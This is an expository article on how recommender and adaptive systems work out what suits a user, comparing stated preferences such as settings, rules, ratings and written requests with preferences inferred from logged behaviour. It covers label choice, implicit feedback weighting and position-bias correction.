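# How adaptive systems learn what suits a user: stated preferences and inference from logged behaviour

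## What it means for a system's behaviour to suit a user

An adaptive personalisation system is software that changes what it does for each person who uses it. News and video feeds do this, as do many online shops, tutoring programs and language-model assistants, and some robots. Every such system needs a standard for which behaviour is right for which person. For example, a news app user might ask for science stories in her settings, but week after week open mostly stories about celebrities. The app then has to choose which kind of story to put in the single slot at the top of her screen.

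The system could show her a science story, as she requested, or a celebrity story, as her clicks suggest. The dispute is about *suitability*, meaning whether a given action by the system is right for this user in a given context. Suitability is judged for an action, such as showing this story in this slot this morning, and not for the story or the user alone. A celebrity story may suit her on the train home but be wrong as an alert during a meeting. Even simple settings depend on context in this way. In the handbook chapter *Adaptive Interfaces and Agents*, Jameson (2007) discusses the key-repeat delay, which is how long a person must hold a key down before the computer starts to repeat it. People who tend to hold keys down too long need a longer delay, and for some of them the best value changes from day to day.

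The user can state the standard through a setting, a rule, a rating or a written request, which gives *user-defined suitability*. Or the system can infer it from the *interaction log*, the record of what the system showed the user and what the user did, which gives *derived suitability*. Two older terms make a similar distinction. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, and a *revealed preference*, a term from economics, is what an observer infers they want from their choices. The news-app user's clicks are a fact, but her preference for celebrity news is an interpretation of them. Her request for "science stories" is also incomplete, since it leaves open how many she wants, how technical they should be, and whether she would mind a celebrity item among them.

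The better source depends partly on what the system needs to know. Jameson describes IBM software that uses both sources to make web pages easier for older people to use. Users ask for a single-column layout, because a program could hardly work out from their behaviour that they would benefit from one. An algorithm works out the best key-repeat delay from a user's typing, because she may not know which setting suits her and explaining the question takes time. Users may also be unable to answer a question yet, since people often cannot state their preferences clearly until they have learned something about the field they are choosing in (Thompson, Göker and Langley, 2004, *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations*).

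### The adaptation loop

Jameson divides the work of an adaptive system into building a user model and applying it. The *user model* is the system's stored description of a user, from which it chooses its actions. In the news app the work runs through five steps and then starts again:

1. *Observe.* The app records that it showed the user twelve stories and that she opened three, all about celebrities.
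2. *Interpret.* It converts the record into evidence about her. Opening a story might count as interest, and leaving it after two seconds might not.
3. *Update the user model.* It raises her score for celebrity news.
4. *Choose an action.* It ranks this morning's stories by her scores, and a celebrity story comes first.
5. *Apply the action.* It puts that story at the top of the screen, perhaps with a large picture and a line explaining the choice.

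Whatever she does with the new screen becomes the next observation.

Logged behaviour enters this loop only as observation, and the system has to interpret it, whereas a user's statement can enter at almost any point. A star rating enters as an observation, much as a click does. A user-edited list of topics goes directly into the user model; Thompson and colleagues mention letting people view and change their own model as a remedy for the distrust that unexplained changes can cause. A rule such as "no celebrity stories before noon" bypasses the model and constrains the choice of action. Jameson gives a working example in I-EMS, an experimental program for filing email, where rules written by the user run alongside rules learned by the program. I-EMS also takes statements at the last step, where it only proposes a folder and the user either clicks to accept it or drags the message somewhere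 else.

A user model can hold more than a list of liked items. Thompson and colleagues built the Adaptive Place Advisor, which recommends restaurants in spoken conversation. Its model covers particular restaurants, the characteristics a user cares about (such as price or parking) and the values she prefers for each, such as Chinese over Indian food. The model therefore shapes the conversation as well as the recommendation. In the sample dialogues, the system asks a new user about parking but stops asking once it has learned her preferences. It treats a request for "a cheap Indian place" as an instruction for tonight's dinner and also as evidence of what she will want at later dinners, though she may have been thinking only of tonight.

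### A correct model and an unsuitable action

An error can enter at any step of the loop, and a single overall measure, such as whether users like the product, does not show which step caused it. Paramythis, Weibelzahl and Masthoff (2010), in *Layered Evaluation of Interactive Adaptive Systems*, therefore proposed that evaluators test each step separately. Evaluators would check whether the input data are reliable, whether the interpretation is valid, whether the user model is accurate, whether the system chooses the right adaptation given that model, and whether it carries the adaptation out well. It matters most to separate the accuracy of the model from the choice of adaptation. Suppose the news app has correctly inferred that its user will open a celebrity story nearly every time she sees one. That does not settle whether such a story should have the top slot, and a designer could use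 the same model to show her fewer of them.

A system can correctly record what a user does and still behave in a way that doesn't suit her, as Smart Menus, a feature of Microsoft software from around 2000, illustrate. The software hid menu commands that a person rarely used and showed a command again once she had selected it. Selections are easy to count, so there was little risk of error about which commands she used. But practised users can find a command almost without attention when it is always in the same place, and Jameson notes that even small changes to a layout can destroy this ability. He reports a field study by McGrenere, Baecker and Booth in which experienced users of Word 2000 spent several weeks with a version whose menus they edited themselves. Most of them preferred it to Smart Menus, though opinions varied a good deal. The two versions differed both in who picked the commands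 and in when the menus moved, so the study does not show which difference explains the preference.

Jameson also describes a clearer example, an office system that learned how the occupant of a room operated the fan and window shades. It then either acted by itself or asked permission in a box that interrupted work on the computer. People could choose between the two for each kind of action, but many were still dissatisfied. The designers then added a small separate screen for announcements and requests, and acceptance rose significantly. Jameson attributes the improvement to how the system presented its proposals, and mentions no change in what it had learned about people.

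Researchers can also test the early steps without a live user. The developers of I-EMS took 5,100 messages that one person had filed over three months and gave them to the learning program in batches of 100, having it predict the folders for each new batch before it saw the answers. The user's own rules and the learned rules together left fewer messages without a prediction than either set did alone, with no loss of accuracy compared with the user's own rules. This is good evidence about the model, if only for one person's mail, but it doesn't show whether people find the proposed folders helpful or a nuisance. Jameson warns that the convenience of such simulations leads researchers to neglect studies with real users. In the news app example, a test on old logs would rate a ranking full of celebrity stories highly because it predicts the user's clicks, but the test can't settle whether clicks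 are the right standard when they conflict with her stated preferences.

### Who makes the change

The user changes an *adaptable* system, such as the Word version with editable menus, while an *adaptive* system, such as Smart Menus, changes itself.

Adaptable systems depend on their users to tailor them. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (2026) summarises research which found that people rarely tailor their software, and usually do so at first setup, after something breaks or when their surroundings change. A follow-up two decades later found the same barriers. The news-app user may never state her preferences again after picking topics on the day she installed the app.

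In a well-known debate held at two conferences, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes argued about how much software should leave to the user (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997). Shneiderman, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces where people act on visible objects and see the result at once, wanted users to be able to predict what their software would do and to take responsibility for it. He showed a film database that people search by moving sliders. Maes, who built software agents that learn a person's habits and act on their behalf, replied that users would have to delegate because they were too untrained and the web was too large and changeable for sliders. She said she would not repair her own car even if the engine had a perfect interface. Both made concessions. Shneiderman accepted adaptive algorithms "below the table" as long as the visible interface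 stayed predictable, and Maes called the two approaches complementary and insisted that users must be able to bypass the agent. She observed that they disagreed partly because Shneiderman had in mind mostly professionals with well-ordered data, while she was thinking of people who spent a few hours a week on the web.

*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of robots that interact with people, makes finer distinctions. It separates three terms by who starts the change, how it comes about and how far it reaches. In *customisation*, the user sets one of a fixed range of options, such as the robot's voice. In *adaptation*, the robot responds to its surroundings or to what people in general tend to need, as when it turns to face whoever is speaking, and it need not keep any record of the individual. In *personalisation*, the robot infers things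 about one person and stores them in a user model that it keeps updating. The news app offers customisation when it provides a topic list and personalisation when it learns from clicks. Andriella and colleagues describe the three as regions on a continuum rather than a strict taxonomy, because a single encounter often involves all of them.

Other fields use the words differently. *Adaptive Learning Mechanisms for Learning Management Systems* (2025) reports that education research has no agreed definitions of the terms for fitting teaching to the learner, and that some writers treat them as synonyms. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) classes a system as nonadaptive if it personalises without changing its behaviour while it runs. A recipe recommender that only filters by a stored dietary restriction would be nonadaptive under this definition.

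Calling a system "adaptive" also doesn't specify what kind of evidence it uses. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) cites a scheme by Streicher and Smeddinck in which whether the system or the user determines the change is a separate design dimension from whether the signals that control it are explicit or implicit. For example, a film recommender that learns only from star ratings is fully adaptive, though it uses only what its users deliberately tell it.

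### Between a statement and a log

*Explicit feedback* is an act meant to tell the system something. *Implicit feedback* is an act done for another purpose, such as opening a story to read it, that the system treats as evidence. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual trade-off, in which explicit feedback is clear but scarce and implicit feedback is plentiful but noisy. Jameson compares collecting explicit feedback to interviewing someone, and says that collecting implicit feedback is like eavesdropping unless the user knows what the system gathers and why.

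Actual behaviour is hard to sort into the two kinds. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* counts pressing "like" as explicit, while Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, count it as implicit. It makes more sense to ask how much of the standard the user supplied on purpose and how much the system had to fill in, which is a matter of degree.

Suppose the news-app user gives five stars to a story about a comet. Although this feedback is explicit, she has stated only her opinion of one story that she has already read. The system has to infer whether she wants more about comets, more astronomy or more by the same writer. A rating is thus a stated preference about one item and evidence for inferring preferences about others.

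Then she presses "Not interested" on a report of an actor's wedding. Li and colleagues class this press as explicit feedback too. She clearly doesn't want this story, but the system has to guess what else she doesn't want. She may be tired of weddings, of this actor or of all celebrity news, or she may have read the story somewhere else. A broad guess leads to a very different feed from a narrow one.

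Following an account lies further along the scale. If she follows an astronomer, showing her that astronomer's posts carries out a request. If the system also recommends other astronomers, it is treating the follow as evidence of a wider taste. But she might follow a cousin out of politeness, with no wish to read his posts. She might also follow accounts to train the feed. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on TikTok users who followed people and shared their posts to influence what the app recommended to themselves and to others.

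Li and colleagues found a good deal of this kind of steering in interviews with 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Interviewees skipped posts quickly, or clicked on them deliberately, because they expected the system to draw conclusions. They used this *intentional implicit feedback*, as the paper calls it, mainly to make their feeds more varied and more relevant. Interviews cannot show how common the habit is, or whether it works, but it makes the usual reading of a log less reliable. The paper opens with an illustrative user who rushes past videos of a kind she normally enjoys, hoping to see something different. A system that treats a fast skip as dislike would misjudge her taste, even if it then showed her the variety she wanted. Some feeds now let users ask for this directly in a written request.

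## How users state what they want, and how systems carry it out

A user can state what she wants in a written request, which gives her the most freedom. She can also flip a switch, drag a slider, write a rule, rate an item or say which of two items she prefers. These forms differ in how fully they let her express what she means.

### Switches, sliders and rules

A switch or slider lets the user pick one value on a scale that a designer has chosen. The news app might offer a slider for celebrity news that runs from "none" to "lots". The system only looks up the value and adjusts the ranking, so it has almost nothing to interpret. The user can't express a distinction that has no slider of its own, such as disliking gossip but enjoying long interviews with actors.

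Numerical weights can be hard for users to choose. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) describes a system for building feeds on the social network Bluesky, in which users attach weights to authors and keywords. A post's score falls as the post ages and moves up or down with the weights it matches, so a weight of +2 on a topic raises those posts without removing any others. Of the seven people who tried an early version, one changed weights only in steps of one, while three were comfortable with steps of five or more. Of the ten who tried a larger version, one called the choice of a number random and wanted the system to make it. Another missed the weights when they were gone, because they found pressing plus or minus easier than coming up with a word.

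An if-then rule joins a condition to an action, so the user can say when something should happen as well as how much. The system tests each item against the condition and carries out the action where it holds. Suppose the news-app user wants "fewer celebrity stories". To make this a rule, someone has to find a condition that a program can test and an action that it can perform. One attempt is: *if a story is about a celebrity, subtract 2 from its score.* The number already goes beyond what she said, and it doesn't guarantee that she will see fewer such stories, because on a slow news day they might still come out on top. The condition causes more trouble, as it gives no clear answer on stories like these:

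1. A film star testifies before a parliamentary committee about online abuse.
2. An astronomer who hosts a popular television programme explains why a comet has broken up.
3. A newspaper investigates safety on film sets, starting from an accident that injured a famous actor.

She might want the testimony as political news, or she might be tired of that film star in any setting. The comet story is the kind of science story she asked for when she installed the app, but many people would call its presenter a celebrity. The app could get a definite answer for all three stories by testing whether each one names anyone on a fixed list of famous people, but nobody would have checked whether she agreed with the results.

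People who used Pilot ran into the same difficulty with keywords. One wanted less political content, found no keywords that captured it, and lowered the priority of particular authors instead. Another excluded a dietary term and emptied the feed, because the filter also removed useful posts that mentioned the word. In the larger version of Pilot, a language model tags each post with short topics, and a rule can match those tags by meaning. Switching the dietary rule to topic matching restored the feed. The designers made exclusions harder to trigger than inclusions because users can see when a rule lets in too much but not when it removes too much.

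### Ratings and comparisons

Rating an item takes less work than writing a rule, because the user doesn't have to describe what she likes. The system looks for patterns in her ratings and other people's, and uses them to predict what she would think of items she hasn't seen. However, it never learns the reasons for her ratings. In the second study, the simplest version of Pilot had only buttons under each post for indicating how much the user wanted to see similar posts. Eight of the ten participants at some point judged a post on something other than its topic, such as the credibility of its source. One person pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design.

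Users do not always give the same item the same rating. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated the same film trailers several times. Only 35% of them gave constant ratings, about half gave two different ratings, and 15% gave three or more.

This inconsistency limits how accurate any recommender can appear to be. Suppose each rating is the user's settled opinion plus a random error with standard deviation σ. A recommender that predicted her settled opinions exactly would still have a root-mean-square error (the usual measure) of σ, all of it due to her inconsistency. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* argues that this effect can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two recommenders when people rate the same items again.

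Asking users to rate an item again can also reduce error. If the errors are independent, the average of *n* ratings has an error of σ/√*n*, so a second rating cuts it by about 30%. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) had users re-rate items and used the new ratings to remove noise from existing data, which made recommendations considerably more accurate. They considered re-rating everything impractical, so they also studied the gains from repeating only some ratings. However, a changed rating is not always noise, since someone who gives a film five stars in spring and three in autumn may have changed her mind. Averaging the two ratings would hide that change.

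With comparisons, the user says which of two items she would rather have. A standard way to use the answers, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every item *i* a score *s*ᵢ and assumes that

P(she picks *i* over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)).

Two items with equal scores each win half the time, and an item that is one point ahead wins about 73% of the time. The system finds the scores that make the user's actual answers most probable. Twelve stories make 66 possible pairs, so in practice the system asks about some pairs and uses the scores to predict the rest.

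When a user compares two stories, she doesn't have to remember what she meant by four stars last month. However, the formula that predicts her choices uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every story's score would leave the predictions unchanged. Her answers therefore don't show whether she wants to see either story. For example, she might always choose a story about an actor's wedding over one about his divorce, yet prefer to see neither.

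### Free text and a large catalogue

Users writing free text can specify a meaning, a mood, an exception or a condition, such as "celebrity news only when it's about their work". The system then has to work out what the sentence implies for every item it could show. A language model can do this for a few dozen items by judging each one against the request, but a large platform may have billions, far too many to query the model about each one for every new request. The platform could instead reorder only the items it has already selected for the feed, but this helps little if hardly any of them fit the request.

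Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, move most of this work to before the user types anything. They demonstrated the method on films, in three steps:

1. *Invent requests.* A language model wrote requests that users of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, might make. They ranged from one-off moods to lasting bans and goals for personal growth.
2. *Simulate judgements.* Another language model scored how well randomly chosen films met a request. This produced 220,000 examples.
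3. *Distil the judgements.* The researchers trained two *embedding models*, which turn text into lists of numbers. One produces a list *f*(*u*, *r*) for a user *u* with a request *r*, and the other a list *g*(*i*) for an item *i*. Training adjusted both until multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results came close to the simulated judgement.

The predicted satisfaction of user *u* with item *i*, given request *r*, is *v*(*u*, *i*, *r*) ≈ *f*(*u*, *r*)ᵀ*g*(*i*). The item embeddings *g*(*i*) don't depend on the request, so the system can compute and store them in advance. When a user types a sentence, the system computes one new embedding, *f*(*u*, *r*), and takes its dot product with the stored ones. This takes little enough computation that the system can search the whole catalogue. The ranking combines the result with predictions of what the user will click or like,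 giving it a weight that the platform chooses.

Under this method, a request for "fewer celebrity stories" would produce a definite score for the comet story, but that score would approximate a language model's guess about what someone who writes such a sentence wants. The user would see only the resulting order. Pilot instead uses its language model to translate a request into proposed rules, which take effect only once the user accepts them. She can therefore catch a misreading, though the rules may be as literal as any she could write herself. For example, a participant who asked for academic papers received the keyword "academic", which few academic papers would contain.

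In one of the sample results for CTRL-Rec, the request "Movies with a green ogre" returned two *Shrek* films first, followed by *Kung Fu Panda*, *Jumanji* and *Hook*. The method ranks films by score, so it fills the remaining places with the next-highest-scoring films even when they don't meet the request.

Carroll and colleagues used simulation to test how far requests can move a feed. They drew pairs of MovieLens users and measured how close one user's recommendations could come to the other's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap. Letting a language model playing the user also write requests, and revise them up to three times, cut the remaining distance by 30 to 45%. The simulated user could see the target feed, though, and real users seldom have such an exact goal.

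The researchers therefore also ran a study with 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site. Each person spent eight minutes looking for their ideal recommendations with genre and decade filters alone, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. The order varied between people. On seven-point scales, they rated the version with requests as follows:

| Measure | With requests | Filters only | Significant difference? |
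|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences | 6.2 | 3.2 | yes |
| Control over recommendations | 5.4 | 4.4 | yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 5.7 | 4.9 | yes |
| Effort | 3.6 | 3.4 | no |

The share of recommended films that people had already watched fell from 15% to 5%. They marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, but the difference was not significant. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the requests did not reduce engagement, but 19 people are too few to rule out a modest loss. The gain in ease of expression is much larger and harder to dismiss. However, the participants were film enthusiasts, who can say things like "the same vibe as *Her* but not about AI", and most of the films were well known, so the language models' training data probably covered them. News stories would be harder because most are new each day.

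This method also can't represent the "fewer" in "fewer celebrity stories", because "fewer" describes the feed as a whole, while *v*(*u*, *i*, *r*) scores each item without regard to what else is on the screen. A user might welcome one celebrity story among twenty stories but find the sixth tiresome, even if all six are equally good. Carroll and colleagues leave requests such as "half of this type and half of that" to future work.

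### What people leave out of a request

The Letterboxd users could revise a request as soon as they saw its results, but a person who writes a standing description of a feed has to anticipate posts she hasn't seen. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this difficulty an *articulation gap*. People know roughly what they want but don't foresee the decisions their description leaves open, such as how much sarcasm belongs in a feed of light humour. The paper relates this to two findings from psychology. People think they understand something in detail until they have to explain it step by step, and when they plan, they tend to imagine everything going well. So they describe the posts they hope for and forget to exclude the ones that would spoil the feed.

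One participant asked for live scores, injury reports and trade rumours without naming a sport, and got a feed mostly about soccer. Another wanted news about "my community" but didn't say where that was.

Popowski and colleagues built an interviewer to find such omissions before the system assembles a feed. A language model asks one question at a time, first about the feed's purpose, then its topics, and then qualities such as tone. It offers examples with each question, and the user marks how important each answer is. In the two cases above, it asked which leagues the sports fan followed and which region the other participant meant. The model then writes a long specification, which the system uses to filter and rank real Bluesky posts.

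The experiment's 400 participants first described a feed in their own words. About half then went through the interview, while the others wrote a second description, guided by written advice to consider purpose, topics, feelings and things to avoid. Each participant saw the feeds from both descriptions side by side, in random order, and rated the top twenty posts in each.

| Second description came from | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
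|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The written-advice group received much the same guidance as the interviewer, but this reminder of what to think about made little difference, and many people hardly changed their text. Specific questions with examples worked better, though the effect was modest. People approved of 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disapproved of 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in their original feeds. In a feed of twenty posts, that is roughly one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. After allowing for differences between raters, the odds of a higher rating were 1.28 times as great for posts from the interview feeds. Participants may have guessed which feed they had worked harder on and favoured it.

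More detail could also make a feed worse. Many of those who preferred their original feed found the interview feed repetitive. One Star Wars fan got less Star Wars content after the interview, because the pool of posts was small and the fan's other preferences diluted the most important one. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could help someone describe a feed that the existing posts couldn't fill.

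The feed may not follow the user's standard alone, because participants often adopted the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. They also became harder to please. Participants who had not been interviewed had 1.36 times the odds of giving higher ratings to posts from their original feeds, compared with those who had. Popowski and colleagues infer that people partly construct their preferences while answering, and recommend that systems treat suggestions as provisional. If so, the finished specification is *user-defined suitability* in that the user agreed to it, but some of its content comes from the language model. Different examples might have led the user to approve a different feed. The study measured satisfaction in a single session, so it can't show whether people would still endorse their answers a month later.

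### Different controls for different work

The Pilot studies suggest that no single way of stating preferences is enough. In the early study, participants used filters for things they were certain about and weights for matters of degree. One person avoided filters for fear of missing something. Participants usually thought about inclusion filters in advance and refined them by trial. They created exclusion filters in reaction to a post that annoyed them, usually by clicking on the offending word or author.

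For the second study, Goyal and colleagues built three versions, each adding controls to the one before. The simplest had the preference buttons under each post. The middle version added keyword and author filters, written requests and a visible list of the user's stated preferences. The fullest added weights, matching by meaning, explanations, a history that users could roll back, and clickable topic labels inside each post. Everyone started with the simplest version, and half the participants then used the fullest version before the middle one.

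None of the ten participants chose just one version when asked which they wanted. Six set a general direction with the broad controls and then made small corrections from within the feed. With the fullest version, nine still used the buttons under posts, and only four wrote a request. The topic labels were especially useful because someone looking at a post about Elon Musk and podcasts could ask for more of one topic and less of the other, which rating the whole post doesn't allow.

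Four participants found a simpler version more demanding than a fuller one, mainly because they couldn't tell what their actions had done or how to fix a mistake. The researchers had expected each added layer of controls to feel like more work. Eight people said they trusted how the simplest version interpreted their wishes. Nine said this of the fullest version and six of the middle one, which displayed a user's rules but not their effects. One person said the controls got in the way of reading in the simplest version, compared with three in the middle version and five in the fullest.

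Quick reactions also create work later. One participant expected that pressing buttons would gradually spoil the feed, and that they would return every couple of days to repair it. Goyal and colleagues call this *preference debt*, the upkeep that accumulates as old rules and reactions stop matching what the user wants. Seven participants thought they would press the buttons constantly but open the list of preferences only every week or two. These are predictions by ten people, nearly all from scientific or technical fields, after a session of about 75 minutes. They are better evidence of how people divide the work between controls than of how many would keep doing it.

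### The effort of stating anything

Few people customize their software, and industry research that Carroll and colleagues cite found that few use the controls on recommendation feeds either. A classic laboratory experiment suggests that ease of use isn't enough to get people to customize.

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Findlater and McGrenere had 27 students select items from three kinds of menu, each with room for four items in a top section. In the static menu, those four items never changed. In the adaptive menu, the system filled the section with recently and frequently used items. In the adaptable menu, the section started empty and students could fill it by clicking arrows. The task was a sequence of 200 selections taken from an office assistant's real use of Microsoft Word, with the commands disguised as cities, drinks and so on. Students went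 through each sequence twice and could customise the adaptable menu in between.

On the second run, the average times were 307 seconds for the static menu, 319 for the adaptable one and 332 for the adaptive one. The static menu had an unfair advantage, since the researchers had filled its top section with the items the task would use most. Even so, the 22 students who customised their menus properly were about as fast with the adaptable menu (301 seconds) as with the static one (302 seconds). Fifteen students liked the adaptable menu best, eight the adaptive and four the static, although the adaptable menu's lead over the adaptive one was not statistically significant.

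The other five students either didn't customise at all or customised only partly, with little benefit. Four of these five had used the adaptable menu first, before seeing how a well-filled top section could help. This explains why the results depended on the order of the menus. Students who used the adaptable menu first were slower with it than with the static one, while the others were about equally fast with both and slower with the adaptive menu. Findlater and McGrenere concluded that people may need examples before they see the benefit of customising. There is still little evidence for this explanation. A follow-up in the thesis *Comparing static, adaptable, and adaptive menus* (2004) found no statistically significant effect of earlier exposure, though it had little power to detect one.

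Not customising can also be a sensible choice. Students spent an average of 142 seconds customising, and those who did it properly then saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu. At that rate, it takes more than 1,000 selections to recover that time, or about five months of the office assistant's use of those menus. Curating a feed may not be worth the effort either. Five participants in the second Pilot study said that curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one, and one would make the effort for research papers but not for travel or food.

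Other wishes are hard to state no matter how hard a person tries. One Pilot participant wanted opinion pieces but pointed out that they aren't labelled with the word "opinion". Six of the ten participants wanted more variety, better balance or an occasional surprise, but none of the three versions let them ask for it. One wanted about a tenth of the feed to be chosen without regard to their preferences. Another thought that users may not fully know what they want, and that the system should provide diversity without making them specify it. To do that, the system would have to infer the right amount from their behaviour.

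## How systems infer suitability from logs

A system that infers suitability from behaviour has to turn records such as "opened the comet story at 7:42" into a score for every story it could show tomorrow. The news app could do this in four steps:

1. *Log the exposure and the act.* *Exposure* is what the system showed the user, and in which position. The app records this along with what she opened and how long she stayed. Without it, a story she ignored would look the same as one she never saw.
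2. *Choose a label.* The label is the outcome that counts as success, such as a click, the time spent reading or a return visit.
3. *Train a predictor.* A program looks for patterns that connect users and stories with the label, and uses them to predict the label for new stories.
4. *Rank by prediction.* The story with the highest prediction gets the top slot.

Programs do most of this work, but a designer chooses the label, and that choice is itself a specification of what suits the user.

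### Choosing the label

Suppose that in one week the app showed its user 40 stories of each of three kinds, in similar positions, and logged the following:

| Kind of story | Stories opened | Minutes spent reading | Openings followed by another visit that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | 20 | 10 | 3 |
| Science | 8 | 32 | 2 |
| Local news | 6 | 9 | 5 |

A predictor trained on clicks would rank celebrity stories first, one trained on reading time would rank science first, and one trained on return visits would rank local news first, perhaps because the user was following a train strike that week. All three could predict their labels accurately, but the log doesn't show which label is the right measure of suitability. *Derived suitability* therefore always includes a standard stated by the designer rather than the user.

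Müller (2004), in *Can user models be learned at all?*, writes the label for an item *x* as *o*(*x*) = int(obs(*x*)), where obs(*x*) is the observed act and int is the interpretation that the system's designers built in. The user's actual interest in *x* is separate and is not in any log. The observation can mislead, as when someone goes for coffee and leaves a page open. The interpretation can also be wrong, as when a shop treats a novel bought as a birthday present as evidence of the buyer's own taste. A program trained on *o*(*x*) learns to predict the user's next interaction, and may do so well without capturing the reason for it. For example, a news filter might learn that someone reads work news on her fast computer and lighter stories on her phone. Its predictions would be right until she bought a fast computer for her home, where it would offer her work news.

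Small technical decisions also help define what a system treats as suitable. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) trains some of its models on film ratings converted into plain interactions, and tries three minimum ratings for what counts as an interaction. *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models* (2026) records a 1 if a user has bought or rated an item and a 0 otherwise, so a one-star rating counts the same as a five-star one.

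The label also affects which information a predictor relies on. *Clicks Versus Conversion* (2025) compares an online shop model trained on clicks with others trained on outcomes closer to a sale. Shoppers' behaviour was the most important input for all of them. Among the other inputs, the click model relied more on product ratings and traffic, while the others relied more on past sales and the shopper's earlier contact with the product. The click model also stopped improving sooner with more data, so the greater supply of clicks may not be an advantage for a large shop.

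Designers may give a label a name that overstates what it measures. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which describes a ranking method for a short-video platform, lists watch time, time spent in the app, likes and longer-term retention as measures of "user satisfaction". These are all forms of *engagement*, meaning measured use, and people click and watch on impulse as well as out of satisfaction. Developers of language-model assistants face a similar choice of label if they use chat logs to train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts how much people will want a given reply.

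### Why a missing click is not a rejection

A log records no action for most combinations of a user and an item. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, used four weeks of records from about 300,000 television set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes. Only 32 million of the roughly five billion combinations, or 0.6%, included any viewing. A household with no record for a programme might dislike it, might never have heard of it, or might have been watching something else at the time.

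Developers who work with ratings can leave out unrated items, because the ratings include both low and high ones. Viewing records show only what users watched, and so apparently liked. A model trained on these records alone could predict that everyone likes everything and still fit its training data perfectly. Developers therefore have to include the items each user didn't watch, even though not watching an item is only weak evidence of dislike.

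Hu and colleagues' solution was to convert each record into a guess about preference and a degree of confidence in that guess. Let *r*ᵤᵢ be the number of times user *u* watched show *i*, so that watching 70% of it once gives 0.7. The guess *p*ᵤᵢ is 1 if *r*ᵤᵢ is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence is

*c*ᵤᵢ = 1 + α*r*ᵤᵢ,

where α sets how quickly confidence grows with viewing. A value of 40 worked well, giving a weight of 1 to a show the user never watched, 41 to a show watched once and 81 to one watched twice. More viewing makes the system surer that she likes the show, without implying that she likes it more. Someone might watch her favourite film once and a fairly good series every week.

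The model then gives every user a list of numbers *x*ᵤ and every show a list *y*ᵢ. The predicted preference is the product *x*ᵤᵀ*y*ᵢ, and training chooses the lists that minimise

Σᵤ,ᵢ *c*ᵤᵢ(*p*ᵤᵢ − *x*ᵤᵀ*y*ᵢ)² + λ(Σᵤ‖*x*ᵤ‖² + Σᵢ‖*y*ᵢ‖²).

The first sum runs over all five billion combinations, including the blanks. The second part penalises large numbers, which keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Because a blank has a weight of only 1, the model can give a high score to a show that a user has never watched if people with similar histories watched it. The system then recommends such shows to the user. Together, the blanks still have enough weight to keep the model from scoring everything highly.

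Hu and colleagues tested the model on the following week's viewing, leaving out shows that a household had already watched. Each method ranked the shows for each household, and the researchers measured the average position of those the household went on to watch. The top of the list was 0%, and a random order would be expected to average 50%. Ranking by overall popularity gave 16.5%. A model fitted to the raw viewing amounts gave 13.4%, one fitted to the yes-or-no guesses without confidence weights gave 10.5%, and the full method gave 8.6%.

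Every blank gets the same weight, whatever the reason for it. Hu and colleagues chose this to save computation, and suggested that a more careful method would consider whether the show was on at an odd hour or competed with a favourite. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) uses the same model but assigns zero confidence to items the user never touched, which removes them from the first sum.

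Even the positive records needed interpretation, because a television may stay on long after its owner has fallen asleep. Hu and colleagues therefore halved the weight of the third show after a change of channel and reduced the fifth to almost nothing. They also pointed out that their test measured how well the system predicted what people would watch anyway, whereas a recommender should lead people to things they would otherwise have missed. They saw no way to evaluate that without in-depth user studies.

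### Correcting for position

An app that logs exposure can at least separate the stories it showed from those it didn't. But the user may not have looked at everything on her screen. People look more at the top of a list than further down, and this *position bias* can make a worse story appear more popular than a better one.

Suppose story X appears in position 1 and gets 100 clicks in 1,000 showings, while story Y appears in position 5 and gets 40 clicks in 1,000. X seems to be well ahead, with a click rate of 0.10 against Y's 0.04. Now suppose users always look at position 1 but look at position 5 only a quarter of the time. Then users saw Y only about 250 times, so its click rate when seen is about 0.16, which is higher than X's 0.10.

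The calculation treats a click as the result of two events:

P(click) = P(user looks at position *k*) × P(click, given that she looks).

The first factor is the *propensity*, *p*ₖ. An *inverse-propensity correction* counts each click as 1/*p*ₖ clicks, so each of Y's clicks counts as four. This gives the right answer on average, because if a share *r* of the people who see a story would click on it, it gets clicks in a share *p*ₖ*r* of its showings, and dividing by *p*ₖ gives *r*. In *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) showed how to train a ranking program on clicks weighted this way. The weighting applies only to clicks, so there is no need to determine whether a user rejected an unclicked result or never noticed it.

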